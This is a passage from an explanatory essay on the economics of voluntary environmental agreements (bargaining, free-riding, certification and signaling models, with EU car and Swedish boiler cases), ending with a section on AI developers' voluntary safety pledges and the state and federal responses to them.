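| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.428 and 0.424 | 0.673 and 0.668 |
| 1 | 0.355 | 0.71 and 0.55 | 0.91 and 0.80 |

The firm makes no early cut unless the regulator's share of bargaining power is above 0.375. With equal bargaining power, the early cut is small and hardly changes the target. Early action therefore does the most damage when the regulator is toughest, although a tough regulator still gets a better outcome than a weak one.

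Whether a legislature should forbid a regulator to negotiate depends on the regulator's bargaining power. Under a ban, the firm would make its early cut of 0.355 to avoid a law, and welfare would be 0.63. If negotiation is allowed, welfare is 0.25 when the regulator has no bargaining power and 0.80 when it has all of it. In this example, banning and allowing negotiation are equally good when the regulator's share of the bargaining power is about 0.41. Fleckinger and Glachant prove that there is always such a threshold, but its position depends on the costs and benefits.

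A ban on negotiating would have to bind the regulator before the firm makes its early cut. After that, both sides prefer a deal to a fight over a law, so a regulator that had only promised not to negotiate would break its promise.

### Changing the strictness of a law

Early action doesn't affect welfare in Fleckinger and Glachant's variant where a law is certain to pass and the regulator influences only how strict it is. Suppose the legislature would require a cut of 0.5 on its own, and the regulator incurs a cost of (*L* − 0.5)² to get it to require *L* instead. The regulator would push for 0.75, and welfare after the cost of the effort would be 0.875. A firm that cuts 0.646 early provides the same welfare without a law, so the regulator doesn't seek one.

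Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that welfare is also unaffected if the two sides can bargain, because the firm would then do nothing early. This is right if the firm has all the bargaining power, since it can negotiate a target of 0.646, but doubtful if the regulator is tough. A tough regulator would get 0.75 from a firm that had done nothing, and welfare would be 0.94. If the firm had already cut 0.646, however, it could refuse to do more, because the regulator would no longer find a law worth the effort. Early action would then reduce welfare here as well.

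In another variant, the firm lobbies against the law while the regulator argues for it. The chance of a law still falls as the early cut grows, and the main model's results hold.

### A program offered after a tax has failed

In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator negotiates while the law is still a threat. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) reverses the order. Firms first decide whether to adopt a clean technology. The regulator then decides whether to propose a pollution tax, which the legislature may reject. If there is no tax, the regulator can offer a voluntary program that pays part of the technology's cost. In this model, early action that prevents the tax raises welfare.

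An invented example shows why. From a starting point of 0, welfare would rise to 8 with the tax or 4 with the voluntary program. Proposing the tax lowers welfare by 1, and the tax has an even chance of passing. If it fails, the regulator can still offer the program. Expected welfare from proposing the tax is therefore 5 (half of 8, plus half of 4, minus 1), so the regulator prefers this to offering the program straight away, which gives 4.

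Now suppose the firms with the lowest costs adopt the technology early, which raises welfare to 6 without government action. The tax would still raise welfare to 8, because these firms would have adopted the technology under it anyway. Proposing the tax now gives half of 8 plus half of 6, minus 1, which is also 6. The regulator therefore has no reason to propose it, and society gets 6 instead of 5.

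As in Fleckinger and Glachant's game without bargaining, early action improves what happens if the proposal fails, and the regulator abandons the proposal only if doing so is at least as good as pursuing it. Early action can't lead to a worse deal later, because the program comes after the threat of legislation has gone. In Lyon and Maxwell's calculation, the best subsidy doesn't depend on how many firms have already acted.

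Early action is also worth the firms' money only if it stops the tax altogether. The amount needed depends on the regulator's cost of proposing a tax, much as it depended on the cost of organizing when consumers sought a law. Firms do nothing if the regulator's cost is too high for a proposal to be a threat, or so low that stopping a proposal would cost them more than facing the tax. Between these extremes, the lower the regulator's cost, the more early action it takes to stop a proposal.

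However, firms have no reason to prevent a subsidy, so a regulator that plans to offer a subsidy program instead of a tax removes their motive for acting early. Lyon and Maxwell point out that such a program can reduce welfare even if it is slightly better than the tax, since the threat of the tax might have produced early action that was better than either.

The two models also lead to different advice about cooperation between firms. Lyon and Maxwell want antitrust authorities to leave industry-wide voluntary action alone, because it benefits society when it stops a tax. Fleckinger and Glachant agree that cooperation helps if the regulator can only legislate, but not if it plans to negotiate. When every firm has to sign and the regulator has all the bargaining power, the firm that did the least before the talks determines the target for everyone, because it has the least to lose if the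 talks fail and no law passes. Firms that coordinated would have one member do nothing before the talks, which would lower the target further. Fleckinger and Glachant therefore advise regulators not to negotiate with firms that have coordinated.

### Programs without a threat

The more realistic order of events varies by country. Fleckinger and Glachant argue that theirs suits Europe and Japan, where the prospect of a law usually drives agreements. Lyon and Maxwell had American programs in mind. None of the current and former EPA officials they interviewed mentioned a regulatory threat as important in creating the agency's voluntary programs. All said the agency typically used such programs where it had no legal authority to demand anything.

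Firms joined these programs for modest benefits. Johnson & Johnson, which signed up for several energy-saving programs, got lighting seminars, a telephone hotline and a database for comparing the running costs of electric motors. By most accounts, according to Lyon and Maxwell, the 33/50 program on toxic chemicals grew out of requests from polluters. Dow, DuPont and Monsanto began to cut their emissions when the Toxics Release Inventory made them public, and they asked the EPA for formal recognition.

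This weakens the case for treating 33/50 as a response to the threat of a law but doesn't rule it out. Officials may have created the program for one reason while firms joined it for another, and the link between Sierra Club membership and joining still needs an explanation. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, reports that some scholars think voluntary approaches are most likely to work when backed by a strong regulatory threat. Without such a threat, a program may attract many members and still change little.

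### Who signs and who pays for the inspector

Firms can free-ride on an industry-wide agreement too, as Dawson and Segerson illustrate with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units and earns 100, and cutting emissions by *x* units costs *x*². The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 to 16. If the firms don't achieve this voluntarily, the regulator will impose a tax of 4 per unit, which would lead each firm to cut 2 units.

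| | Cuts by the two firms | Profits | Total cost of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 2 and 2 | 64 and 64 | 8 |
| Both join the agreement | 2 and 2 | 96 and 96 | 8 |
| Only one joins | 4 and 0 | 84 and 100 | 16 |

If both join, either can raise its profit from 96 to 100 by leaving. The remaining firm will then make the whole cut, because it still earns 84, compared with 64 under the tax. In equilibrium, therefore, only one firm cuts emissions. The regulator still gets the reduction it wanted, but the cuts cost society twice as much as they would under the tax. Dawson and Segerson find the same pattern with many firms, where some join, the others free-ride and the industry as a whole earns more than under the tax.

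A stricter target can make the agreement fail. If the regulator wants emissions of 12, a firm acting alone has to cut 8 units, which leaves it with a profit of 36. It would earn the same under the tax, so it gains nothing by acting alone, and having no agreement becomes another possible equilibrium.

Dawson and Segerson assume that firms comply with the agreements they join. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, add an inspector whom the members pay to check on them and punish violations. This makes it harder for agreements to form but increases participation in those that do. Suppose, in the example with a target of 16, that inspection costs each member 25. A firm acting alone would earn 59 and would rather pay the tax. If both firms join, each earns 71, and neither can leave without triggering the tax, so both stay. If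 inspection costs more than 32 per member, even a shared agreement is worse for the firms than the tax, so none forms.

Supporters of voluntary agreements often claim that they are cheaper to enforce than taxes. In McEvoy and Stranlund's model, this is true only if the industry's inspector can monitor firms better than the government can, or threaten them with a heavier penalty, perhaps expulsion from a trade association. The advantage must also be large enough to outweigh the inefficient division of the work.

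### Where the government can't yet enforce a law

If agreements depend on a credible threat, they should fail in countries where the government struggles to enforce existing laws. Their record in such countries is mixed. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements When Regulatory Capacity Is Weak* (Blackman, Lyon and Sisto, 2006) describes four successive agreements with leather tanneries in León, Mexico. The tanneries promised to treat their wastewater within two to four years, and the local authorities promised not to fine them in the meantime. The signatories mostly ignored all four agreements. A review of 13 Colombian agreements found negligible compliance, although a nationwide agreement in Brazil significantly reduced benzene emissions.

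Blackman and colleagues argue that such agreements can still help, because the government can use the grace period to build its ability to enforce the law. Suppose the national government has a 20 percent chance in each of two periods of putting the necessary rules in place, and that rules remain once made. The chance that they exist by the second period is then 36 percent. If the fine is 10 per unit of pollution and local inspectors are ready, a firm expects to pay 3.6 per unit in the second period.

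An agreement removes the fine in the first period, so the firm invests less then. But breaking a well-publicized promise makes a heavier penalty politically acceptable. If the fine doubles to 20, the firm expects to pay 7.2 per unit in the second period and invests more by then. In the simulations by Blackman and colleagues, an agreement can raise welfare when effective regulation is unlikely and the agreement allows a large increase in penalties. If officials don't impose the heavier penalties, the agreement only gives firms a period without fines. The Mexican tanneries seem to have expected that outcome.

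### The European carmakers

The European Commission negotiated with carmakers while it could still propose a law. In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised that its members' new cars would average 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer by 2008. The Japanese and Korean associations then made the same promise for 2009. The European Union's goal was 120 grams, so the agreed target was less strict than the regulator wanted, as the bargaining models predict.

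The carmakers made progress but missed the target. New cars sold in the European Union averaged about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2008. The Commission had announced in 2007 that it would propose a law, and the Union adopted Regulation 443/2009, which set an average of 130 grams. The limit took effect in stages from 2012 to 2015, and manufacturers that exceeded it were fined.

The law was stricter than the agreement but looser than the original goal, and it took full effect seven years after the agreement's deadline. Whether the agreement weakened the law depends on what would have happened without the agreement. If European governments would have passed a binding limit around 2000, the agreement delayed lower emissions by years. If carmakers would have defeated such a limit, the agreement may have brought some reductions that would not otherwise have happened, and the Commission could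 later cite the missed target as a strong argument for legislating.

Fleckinger and Glachant's model can't be used to choose between these possibilities, because in it the firm always meets the target it signs and the regulator never returns to the legislature. The Commission did return to the legislature, because it had agreed to hold back a law only as long as the carmakers met their target.

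## What the regulator cannot observe: hidden costs and hidden danger

Most of the models so far assume that the regulator knows what a cut in pollution costs, how much harm it prevents and whether the firm has made it. Firms usually know these things better than officials do, so a voluntary action can change what the regulator believes as well as how much harm is left. Economists call this effect on beliefs signaling.

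Suppose a chemical company installs a leak detector before any law requires one. Officials might conclude that detectors are cheaper than they had thought, so every plant could have one, or they might suspect that the company has found a danger it hasn't mentioned. Either conclusion favors a tougher rule. But they might also decide that the company runs the plant carefully, which favors a laxer rule or none. They also can't be sure that the detector is there unless somebody has looked inside the plant.

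### Reading a firm's type from what it does

In these models, a firm's type is what only the firm knows about itself, such as whether it can clean up cheaply. In a separating equilibrium, each type acts differently, so the regulator can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike, so the regulator learns nothing about a firm's type from its actions. In a mixed, or semi-separating, equilibrium, one type always takes a given action and another takes it only some of the time, so the action is some evidence of the firm's type but doesn't prove it.

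An action can reveal a firm's type only if it is more worthwhile for one type than for another. If a statement is free and every type would gain equally from making it, it is cheap talk and the regulator ignores it.

The usual solution for such games is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each side does the best it can given its beliefs, and derives those beliefs from the other side's strategy using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Bayes' rule does not determine the regulator's beliefs when a firm does something that no type of firm was expected to do. The modeller then has to assume what the regulator would believe, and different assumptions can support different equilibria.

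### Going clean to bring on a rule

In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, Denicolò (2008) studies a hidden cost. Two firms can use a cheap dirty technology or an expensive clean one, and one firm, the leader, is better at using the clean one. Both firms know what the clean technology costs. The government doesn't, and given its initial beliefs, it would not require the technology. The leader first decides whether to adopt the clean technology early, and the government then decides whether to require it of both firms. Without a rule, both use the dirty technology from then on.

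In an invented example, the price is 30 minus the two firms' combined output, and each firm chooses how much to sell. Dirty production costs the firms nothing and does harm of 8.125 a unit. Clean production does no harm, but it costs the leader either 3 or 6 a unit and always costs the rival 9 more than that. The government thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the leader's cost is 3.

| Per period | Leader's clean cost is 3 | Leader's clean cost is 6 |
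|---|---|---|
| Leader's profit, both firms dirty | 100 | 100 |
| Leader's profit, only the leader clean | 64 | 36 |
| Leader's profit, rule makes both clean | 144 | 121 |
| Welfare, both firms dirty | 237.5 | 237.5 |
| Welfare, rule makes both clean | 265.5 | 209.5 |

A rule raises welfare by 28 if the clean technology is cheap and lowers it by 28 if it is expensive, so the government wants a rule only if it thinks the technology is probably cheap. The leader wants a rule in both cases, because the rule burdens its rival more. The leader therefore can't persuade the government by announcing that its costs are low, since it would make the same announcement if they were high. The rival can't persuade anyone that costs are high either, because it loses from the rule in both cases.

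Going clean early reduces the leader's profit by 36 if its cost is 3, and by 64 if its cost is 6. In return, a rule would raise its profit by 44 or 21, respectively, in each later period. Whether the leader gains overall depends on how long the rule would last compared with the period before it.

If the rule lasted half as long, the leader would gain at most 22, so it would never go clean early. In this pooling equilibrium, the government fails to adopt a useful rule when the technology is in fact cheap.

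If the rule would last twice as long, the leader would gain 88 with low costs and 42 with high costs. It goes clean only if its costs are low. The government can infer this, so it correctly makes the rule when the leader goes clean and correctly leaves the firms alone when it doesn't.

If the rule lasted four times as long, the gains would be 176 and 84, so even a high-cost leader would go clean if a rule were certain to follow. But if both types went clean, the government would learn nothing about the leader's costs and make no rule. In the mixed equilibrium, a low-cost leader always goes clean and a high-cost leader does so a third of the time. A leader that goes clean is then equally likely to be either type, and the government is indifferent between making the rule and not making it. It makes the rule 76 percent of the time, which leaves the high-cost leader indifferent about going clean.

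In this last case, half of the government's rules are mistakes, and on average it does no better than if it never made a rule. Denicolò calls the high-cost leader's behavior "over-overcompliance" because it can lead to a rule that makes society worse off. In this example, welfare rises slightly, from 237.5 to 244.5, when the high-cost leader goes clean alone. The loss comes from the rule, which forces the rival to do the same at a much higher cost.

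The last case also has a pooling equilibrium, in which nobody cleans up because the government would take early clean-up as a sign of high costs. Denicolò considers it less reasonable, since a low-cost leader has more to gain from cleaning up than a high-cost one.

The conditions for this kind of signal are restrictive. The leader must gain from a rule that raises its own costs, the rule must be desirable only if compliance is cheap, and the government must initially doubt that it is. *A Signalling Model of Environmental Overcompliance* (Denicolò 2000), an earlier version of the paper, also covers a government that would make the rule without further information. In that case, if a high-cost leader would never gain from going clean early, a low-cost leader doesn't go clean early either, because the rule will come anyway.

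The rival can also be a firm that has not yet entered the market. In another of Denicolò's examples, an established firm adopts a clean technology so that the government will require it, and the requirement makes entry unprofitable for a newcomer. The established firm accepts higher costs to remain a monopolist.

His main real-world example is California's gasoline rules of the early 1990s, the same rules that Unocal's patent overlapped with. The refiners' association strongly opposed them, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them. Arco had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the regulators to base their standard on it. The industry became more concentrated after the rules, which suggests that Arco may have gained from its rivals' higher costs. The case fits the signaling model, but it fits equally well with Puller's model of raising rivals' costs, in which the regulator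 can observe compliance costs. To distinguish between the two models, we would need to know what the regulators believed about costs before Arco sold its new gasoline.

Signaling is easier to distinguish from forestalling. A firm trying to forestall a rule would prefer no rule at all, whereas a firm signaling low costs may openly lobby for one. The signaling firm also needs only the government to notice what it has done, so it may clean up a process that its customers never see.

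### Safe firms and dangerous firms

A signal of low danger has the opposite effect, because it gives the regulator a reason to leave a firm alone. In an invented example, a safe firm does harm of 2 and a dangerous one does harm of 10, and only the firm knows which it is. Forty of every 100 firms are dangerous. A rule removes a firm's harm and costs society 4. It costs the firm 6, because the firm also pays the government a fee of 2, which is not a cost to society.

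Without more information, the regulator expects harm of 5.2 from each firm. This is more than 4, so it regulates all of them, at a total cost to society of 400. If it could tell the firms apart, it would regulate only the dangerous ones, and the total would be 280.

Firms can now make a pledge that costs a safe firm 1 and does nothing to reduce harm, so the pledge can only be useful as information. For example, a firm might promise to publish detailed safety records, which it can do cheaply if it has few problems.

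If the pledge costs a dangerous firm 7, the firm won't make it to avoid a rule that costs 6. In this separating equilibrium, only safe firms pledge, so the regulator can exempt every firm that does.

If the pledge costs a dangerous firm only 3, the firm would pledge in return for a guaranteed exemption. But if every firm pledged, the regulator would again expect an average harm of 5.2 and would regulate them all, so pledging would gain them nothing. In a mixed equilibrium, all 60 safe firms and half of the dangerous ones pledge. A quarter of the pledgers are then dangerous, and the pledgers' average harm is 4, so the regulator is indifferent between regulating and exempting them, and it regulates half. A dangerous firm pays 6 if it doesn't pledge. If it does, it pays 3 plus a 50% chance of paying another 6, for an expected cost of 6.

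| Per 100 firms | No pledges | Pledge costs dangerous firms 7 | Pledge costs dangerous firms 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe firms that pledge | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Dangerous firms that pledge | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Firms regulated | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Dangerous firms that escape the rule | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cost of rules plus remaining harm | 400 | 280 | 400 |
| Cost of the pledges | 0 | 60 | 120 |
| Society's total cost | 400 | 340 | 520 |

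In the mixed equilibrium, the regulator gains nothing from the pledges. Rules and remaining harm cost 400, the same as if it regulated every firm. A quarter of the dangerous firms escape the rule, while half of the safe ones are regulated despite their pledge. If the pledges use up real resources, society is worse off by 120. Firms save a total of 120, but the rest of the public loses 240 in added harm and lost fees.

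In another equilibrium, the regulator disbelieves all pledges and regulates every firm, and nobody pledges. When a pledge costs dangerous firms 3, this disbelief is reasonable, because both types of firm would gain by pledging if it won them an exemption. This equilibrium is also better for society than the mixed one, since no one wastes money on pledges. Disbelief is harder to justify when a pledge costs dangerous firms 7. A dangerous firm would then lose by pledging even if it won an exemption, so the regulator should conclude that any firm that pledges is safe.

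Voluntary action can also reveal that a firm is dangerous. Suppose only 20 of every 100 firms are dangerous. The regulator then expects harm of 3.6 from each firm and makes no rule. A safety audit costs 1, and by preventing accidents at the firm's own plant it would save a dangerous firm 5 and a safe firm nothing. Only a dangerous firm has a reason to pay for an audit, so the regulator infers that a firm that does so is dangerous and imposes a rule that costs it 6. A dangerous firm would gain 4 from an audit that nobody noticed but loses 2 if the audit leads to a rule, so it doesn't do one. If the audit saved it 8, it would do the audit and accept the rule.

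### Whether the firm has kept its pledge

A pledge that would cost a dangerous firm 7 to keep separates dangerous firms from the rest only if they have to keep it. If a dangerous firm can pledge, do nothing and pay nothing, and the regulator exempts every firm that pledges, all the dangerous firms will pledge too.

Inspections can restore the difference between the two types. Suppose the regulator catches half of the firms that break their pledge, applies the rule to them and adds a fine. A dangerous firm that pretends then has an even chance of paying the rule's 6 plus the fine, while a firm that doesn't pledge pays 6 for certain, so the fine has to be at least 6 to deter the dangerous firm from pretending. If inspectors catch one in four, the fine has to be at least 18, and if they catch one in ten, at least 54.

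If there is no fine, a dangerous firm gains by making a false promise unless inspectors catch every offender, because at worst it faces the rule it would have faced anyway. A threat to regulate firms that break their word may therefore be enough to make a safe firm keep a promise that costs little, but it won't stop dangerous firms from making promises they don't intend to keep.

### Certification and the firms that stay out

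The regulator can ask for proof first instead of looking for broken pledges afterwards. In certification, someone reliable examines the firm and reports its type, as outside testers might do for an AI model. A dangerous firm can't obtain a certificate of safety at any price, so the regulator can exempt certified firms and regulate the rest.

Certification can still be wasteful, because a firm compares its cost with the firm's own savings rather than society's. In the example with 40 dangerous firms, a safe firm would pay up to 6 for a certificate. Exempting it saves society only 2, the rule's cost of 4 minus the firm's harm of 2. If certification costs 3, every safe firm pays for it and society's total cost rises from 400 to 460.

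In the working paper *Certification as a Rationale for Voluntary Agreements*, González (2011) analyses this problem with a tax. Firms differ in how much damage they do per unit of output. The regulator can't see the differences, so it charges every firm a tax equal to the average damage. Clean firms pay too much and have reason to prove they are clean, because a certified firm pays only for its own damage.

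Suppose damage is spread evenly between 0 and 4 per unit and certification is free. The tax starts at 2, the average damage, so every firm with damage below 2 gets a certificate. The average among the remaining firms is 3, so the regulator raises their tax to 3. Firms with damage between 2 and 3 then get certificates too, the tax on the rest rises to 3.5, and so on until every firm has revealed its damage, a process economists call unraveling. Even firms that would rather stay silent reveal their damage, because the regulator assumes the worst about any firm that doesn't.

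When certification is expensive, the process stops early. In González's numerical example, the product sells for 4 and a firm that pays a tax of *t* produces 4 − *t* units. The regulator can tax only in the second of two periods. A firm that wants a certificate must get it in the first, at a fixed cost for each unit it produces in that period. Solving his equations for three certification costs gives the following results.

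| Certification cost per unit | Share of firms certified | Tax on the others | Welfare per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification not available | 0% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 100% | no others left | 2.67 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 3.20 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 24% | 2.47 | 1.65 |

When certification costs 1, it makes society worse off, although only the cleanest quarter of firms use it. For a firm that does damage of 0.9 a unit, certification reduces first-period profit by 3.5, and the resulting fall in output prevents damage of 0.9. Taxing the firm correctly in the second period is worth only about 0.6 to society. Society therefore loses about 2, but the firm still gains, mostly because its tax rate falls from 2.47 to 0.9.

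When cleaner firms get certified, the tax on the remaining firms rises. These firms do more damage on average than the original group, so the higher tax is closer to the harm they cause as a group. But some of them are cleaner than the new average and now pay more than they should, since a certificate would cost them more than it would save.

The tax on firms that don't come forward doesn't always rise. González also considers a regulator that is unsure whether an industry is mostly clean or mostly dirty. If more clean firms come forward than it expected, the regulator learns that the industry is cleaner than it feared and may lower the tax on the firms that didn't.

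The choice of instrument again determines which firms want to reveal themselves. González contrasts his result with a model by Anthony Heyes in which the regulator sets a standard for how much each firm must clean up. In that model, firms with high cleanup costs, presumably the dirtiest, want to reveal themselves to get a more suitable standard, while firms with low costs do not.

### Learning from the response to a tax

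A regulator can sometimes learn a firm's costs without asking for proof. *The informational value of environmental taxes* (Ambec and Coria, 2021) studies a firm that pays an emissions tax to one authority and must meet a standard set by another. The tax is too low to bring about the best cut in emissions by itself. To save tax, a firm with low costs will still cut more than the standard requires, and the size of its cut reveals its costs.

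In an invented example, cutting *q* units costs the firm *q*²/2 times a cost factor, which is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. The tax is 6 a unit, so the firm would cut until cutting another unit costs 6.

| Firm's cost factor | Cut the tax would produce | Best cut for society |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |

If the standard requires a cut of 4, only the firm with a factor of 1 goes beyond it, so the regulator can't tell the other two apart. If the regulator relaxes the standard to just under 3, the firm with a factor of 2 also goes slightly beyond it. The regulator then knows every firm's costs and can set the right standard for each afterward. Ambec and Coria find that, because a laxer standard reveals this information, a regulator does best to start with one and tighten it later, whether or not the firm has gone beyond the first standard.

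A firm that expects this may hide its costs, which is the ratchet effect again. If the firm with a factor of 2 cuts 3 units, its standard will later rise to 5. If it cuts slightly less than 3, the regulator can't distinguish it from the firm with a factor of 3 and sets a standard of about 4.4 for both. Cutting slightly less costs the firm almost nothing now and saves it about 1.9 in every later period. The firm with a factor of 1 doesn't hide its costs, because it wants to cut 6 units anyway and a standard of 7 adds little to its burden.

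Ambec and Coria find the same pattern more generally. Under certain conditions, the firms with the lowest costs reveal them, while some with slightly higher costs hide theirs. They also point out that the regulator would learn more if it could commit to limiting how far it tightens the standard in response. If it could promise the middle firm a standard no stricter than 4.4, that firm would have no reason to hide its costs. Without such a promise, the regulator would raise the standard to 5 as soon as it learned them.

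The evidence comes from Swedish boilers that emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to acid rain. Sweden has taxed these emissions from large boilers since 1992, while local authorities set a separate standard for each boiler. The sample covers 516 boilers that paid the tax and 223 that faced only a standard. The authorities had revised 60 percent of the standards for taxed boilers and 41 percent of those for untaxed boilers. Taxed boilers were still more likely to face a revision after adjustment for size, industry, county and year.

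The evidence that the tax made standards stricter is weaker. At the first revision, taxed boilers got standards about 14 milligrams per megajoule stricter than untaxed ones, but across all revisions the two groups showed no clear difference. Among taxed boilers, those that emitted furthest below their limit also faced revisions more often, but they got significantly stricter standards only if they were already running when the tax began. Among the boilers already running then, weak evidence suggests that those with equipment to reduce nitrogen oxides got laxer revisions, perhaps as a reward for the investment.

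Local regulators may also have known more about the taxed boilers. Owners of these boilers had to measure and report emissions to pay the tax, while owners of untaxed boilers did not have to report theirs. The more frequent revisions could therefore reflect better measurement, without anyone inferring a boiler's costs from how its owner responded to the tax.

### Whether to wait for the signal

A regulator can learn from a firm's behavior by waiting to see it before setting the rule. In *Adoption incentives and environmental policy timing under asymmetric information*, D'Amato and Dijkstra find that whether waiting is an advantage depends on the policy instrument. In their model, a single firm decides whether to invest in a cleaner technology. Only the firm knows whether the technology will be cheap or expensive for it to run, and investing is best for society in both cases.

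In this example, a factory again starts with 12 units of pollution, and remaining emissions of *E* do damage of *E*²/2. Cutting *a* units with the old equipment costs *a*²/2. New equipment costs 9 to install and reduces the cost of any cut to either a tenth or a fifth of its old level, with equal odds.

Suppose the regulator sets the cap after the factory decides whether to install the new equipment. Without the equipment, the factory would have to cut 6 units, at a cost of 18. If it installs the equipment, the regulator tightens the cap, and the factory has to cut more than 10 units. A low-cost factory would pay about 15 in total, so it invests. A high-cost factory would pay at least 19.9, so it keeps the old equipment. The regulator learns which type it faces, but only because the high-cost factory doesn't make a socially desirable investment. Both types would have invested if the cap had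 been fixed in advance.

With a tax, the regulator encourages investment by waiting until the factory has chosen its equipment before setting the rate. It charges 6 a unit if the factory keeps the old equipment and 2 if it installs the new, so both low-cost and high-cost factories invest. A regulator that commits to a single tax in advance has to set it slightly above 2.1 to persuade the high-cost factory to invest.

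| Average social cost | Regulator commits first | Regulator waits |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | 18.4 | 25.8 |
| Tax | 18.7 | 18.6 |

D'Amato and Dijkstra also find that commitment is usually better with a cap and waiting is usually better with a tax, with exceptions for some investment costs, so hidden costs don't overturn the earlier results about move order. For some investment costs, there are three equilibria under a cap when the regulator waits. In one, both types invest; in another, only the low-cost type invests; and in the third, the high-cost type invests some of the time. Which one occurs depends on what the regulator would believe about a firm that invests.

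In the example, waiting lets the regulator learn about the firm's type only if it uses a cap, and the cap leads one type not to invest. With the tax, both types invest, so the regulator learns nothing about which one it faces.

The regulator can learn little about costs from one firm's decision to invest, since the decision can only be yes or no. In an earlier model with many small firms, D'Amato and Dijkstra assumed that the new technology was either cheap for all of them to run or expensive for all of them. The regulator could then work out the cost from the number of firms that invested, and no single firm could change that number enough to mislead it. By waiting until firms had invested, the regulator achieved the best possible outcome with either a tax or tradable permits. In an industry with only a few large firms, each knows that its choice will affect what the regulator believes,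 and so has reason to consider that effect when deciding whether to invest.

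## What AI developers pledged and what governments did next

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, began making formal safety pledges in 2023, when no American law required them to test a model before releasing it. Three states have since passed laws on the same subject, and members of Congress have proposed stricter ones. For each law, it matters whether officials cited the pledges as a reason to do less, and whether the law required companies to do what they already did.

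### Eight commitments at the White House

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House, listed in the official fact sheet (archived as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The companies pledged to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. They also pledged to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to help outsiders find and report security flaws. The other four commitments were to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish reports on their systems' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. The fact sheet gives no deadlines and no minimum amount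 of testing.

In the same fact sheet, the administration said it was drafting an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation, so it was not offering the pledges as a substitute for law. More companies signed in September. That month's text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), describes the pledges as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime." The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* suggests that this wording might indicate what future regulation would cover.

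Tech Brew (2023) interviewed two academics, Emily Bender and Brandie Nonnecke, who doubted that much would come of the commitments. Both pointed instead to the Federal Trade Commission, which had just opened an investigation into OpenAI. The commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that broke a public commitment might face a case, as Davis Wright Tremaine warned its clients in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

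The executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government, so part of one pledge became a duty within about three months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress had passed no law that would keep the duty in force.

### Company frameworks and the Seoul deadline

Developers also began writing their own safety frameworks, which describe what dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December.

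At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies each promised to have such a framework. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to state the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable and to publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) quotes the promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the most extreme circumstances.

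This went further than the White House commitments, none of which required a company to stop work on a model. But each company chose its own thresholds, so two companies could make the same promise and stop at very different levels of danger.

Many of the companies did publish. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* reports that around the French summit in February 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 released frameworks, and Google DeepMind updated its existing one. The deadline evidently had some effect, although a company can meet it with a weak document.

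### What the frameworks commit a company to do

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) compared one of these documents, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, with a list of 24 categories of AI risk drawn from the research literature. They then classified each passage by how strongly it directed the company to act, from allowing a step, through encouraging and requesting it, to demanding it.

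By their count, the framework requests some evaluation in three of the 24 categories, requests research in three more, and leaves the other 18 to the company's discretion. It demands nothing in any category. A safety advisory group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. The framework also allows OpenAI to release more dangerous systems if other developers have already done so.

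The count of 18 overstates the gap, because OpenAI wrote the framework for severe harms and the list includes issues such as unfair discrimination and environmental damage, which a company may handle elsewhere. The finding that the framework requires nothing also follows partly from the method. Coggins and colleagues reason that the framework is only a PDF file and that the chief executive can decide whether anyone carries out its evaluations, but almost any voluntary policy would fail that test. Because their study covers only what OpenAI's policy permits, a company could score badly on it and still behave carefully.

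Conduct is harder to check because outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. A model card is a report released with a new model that describes the model's abilities and the tests it has passed. In its comparison of state bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that developers were inconsistent about what they put in these cards, when they published them and whether they published them at all.

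The clearest retreat from a pledge came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, which, as Freshfields describes it, makes no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. Anthropic could change its policy without anyone's approval. A law requiring every developer to pause under the same conditions would have removed its stated difficulty of pausing while competitors continued.

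### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024, the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of large models, and the companies that supply their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

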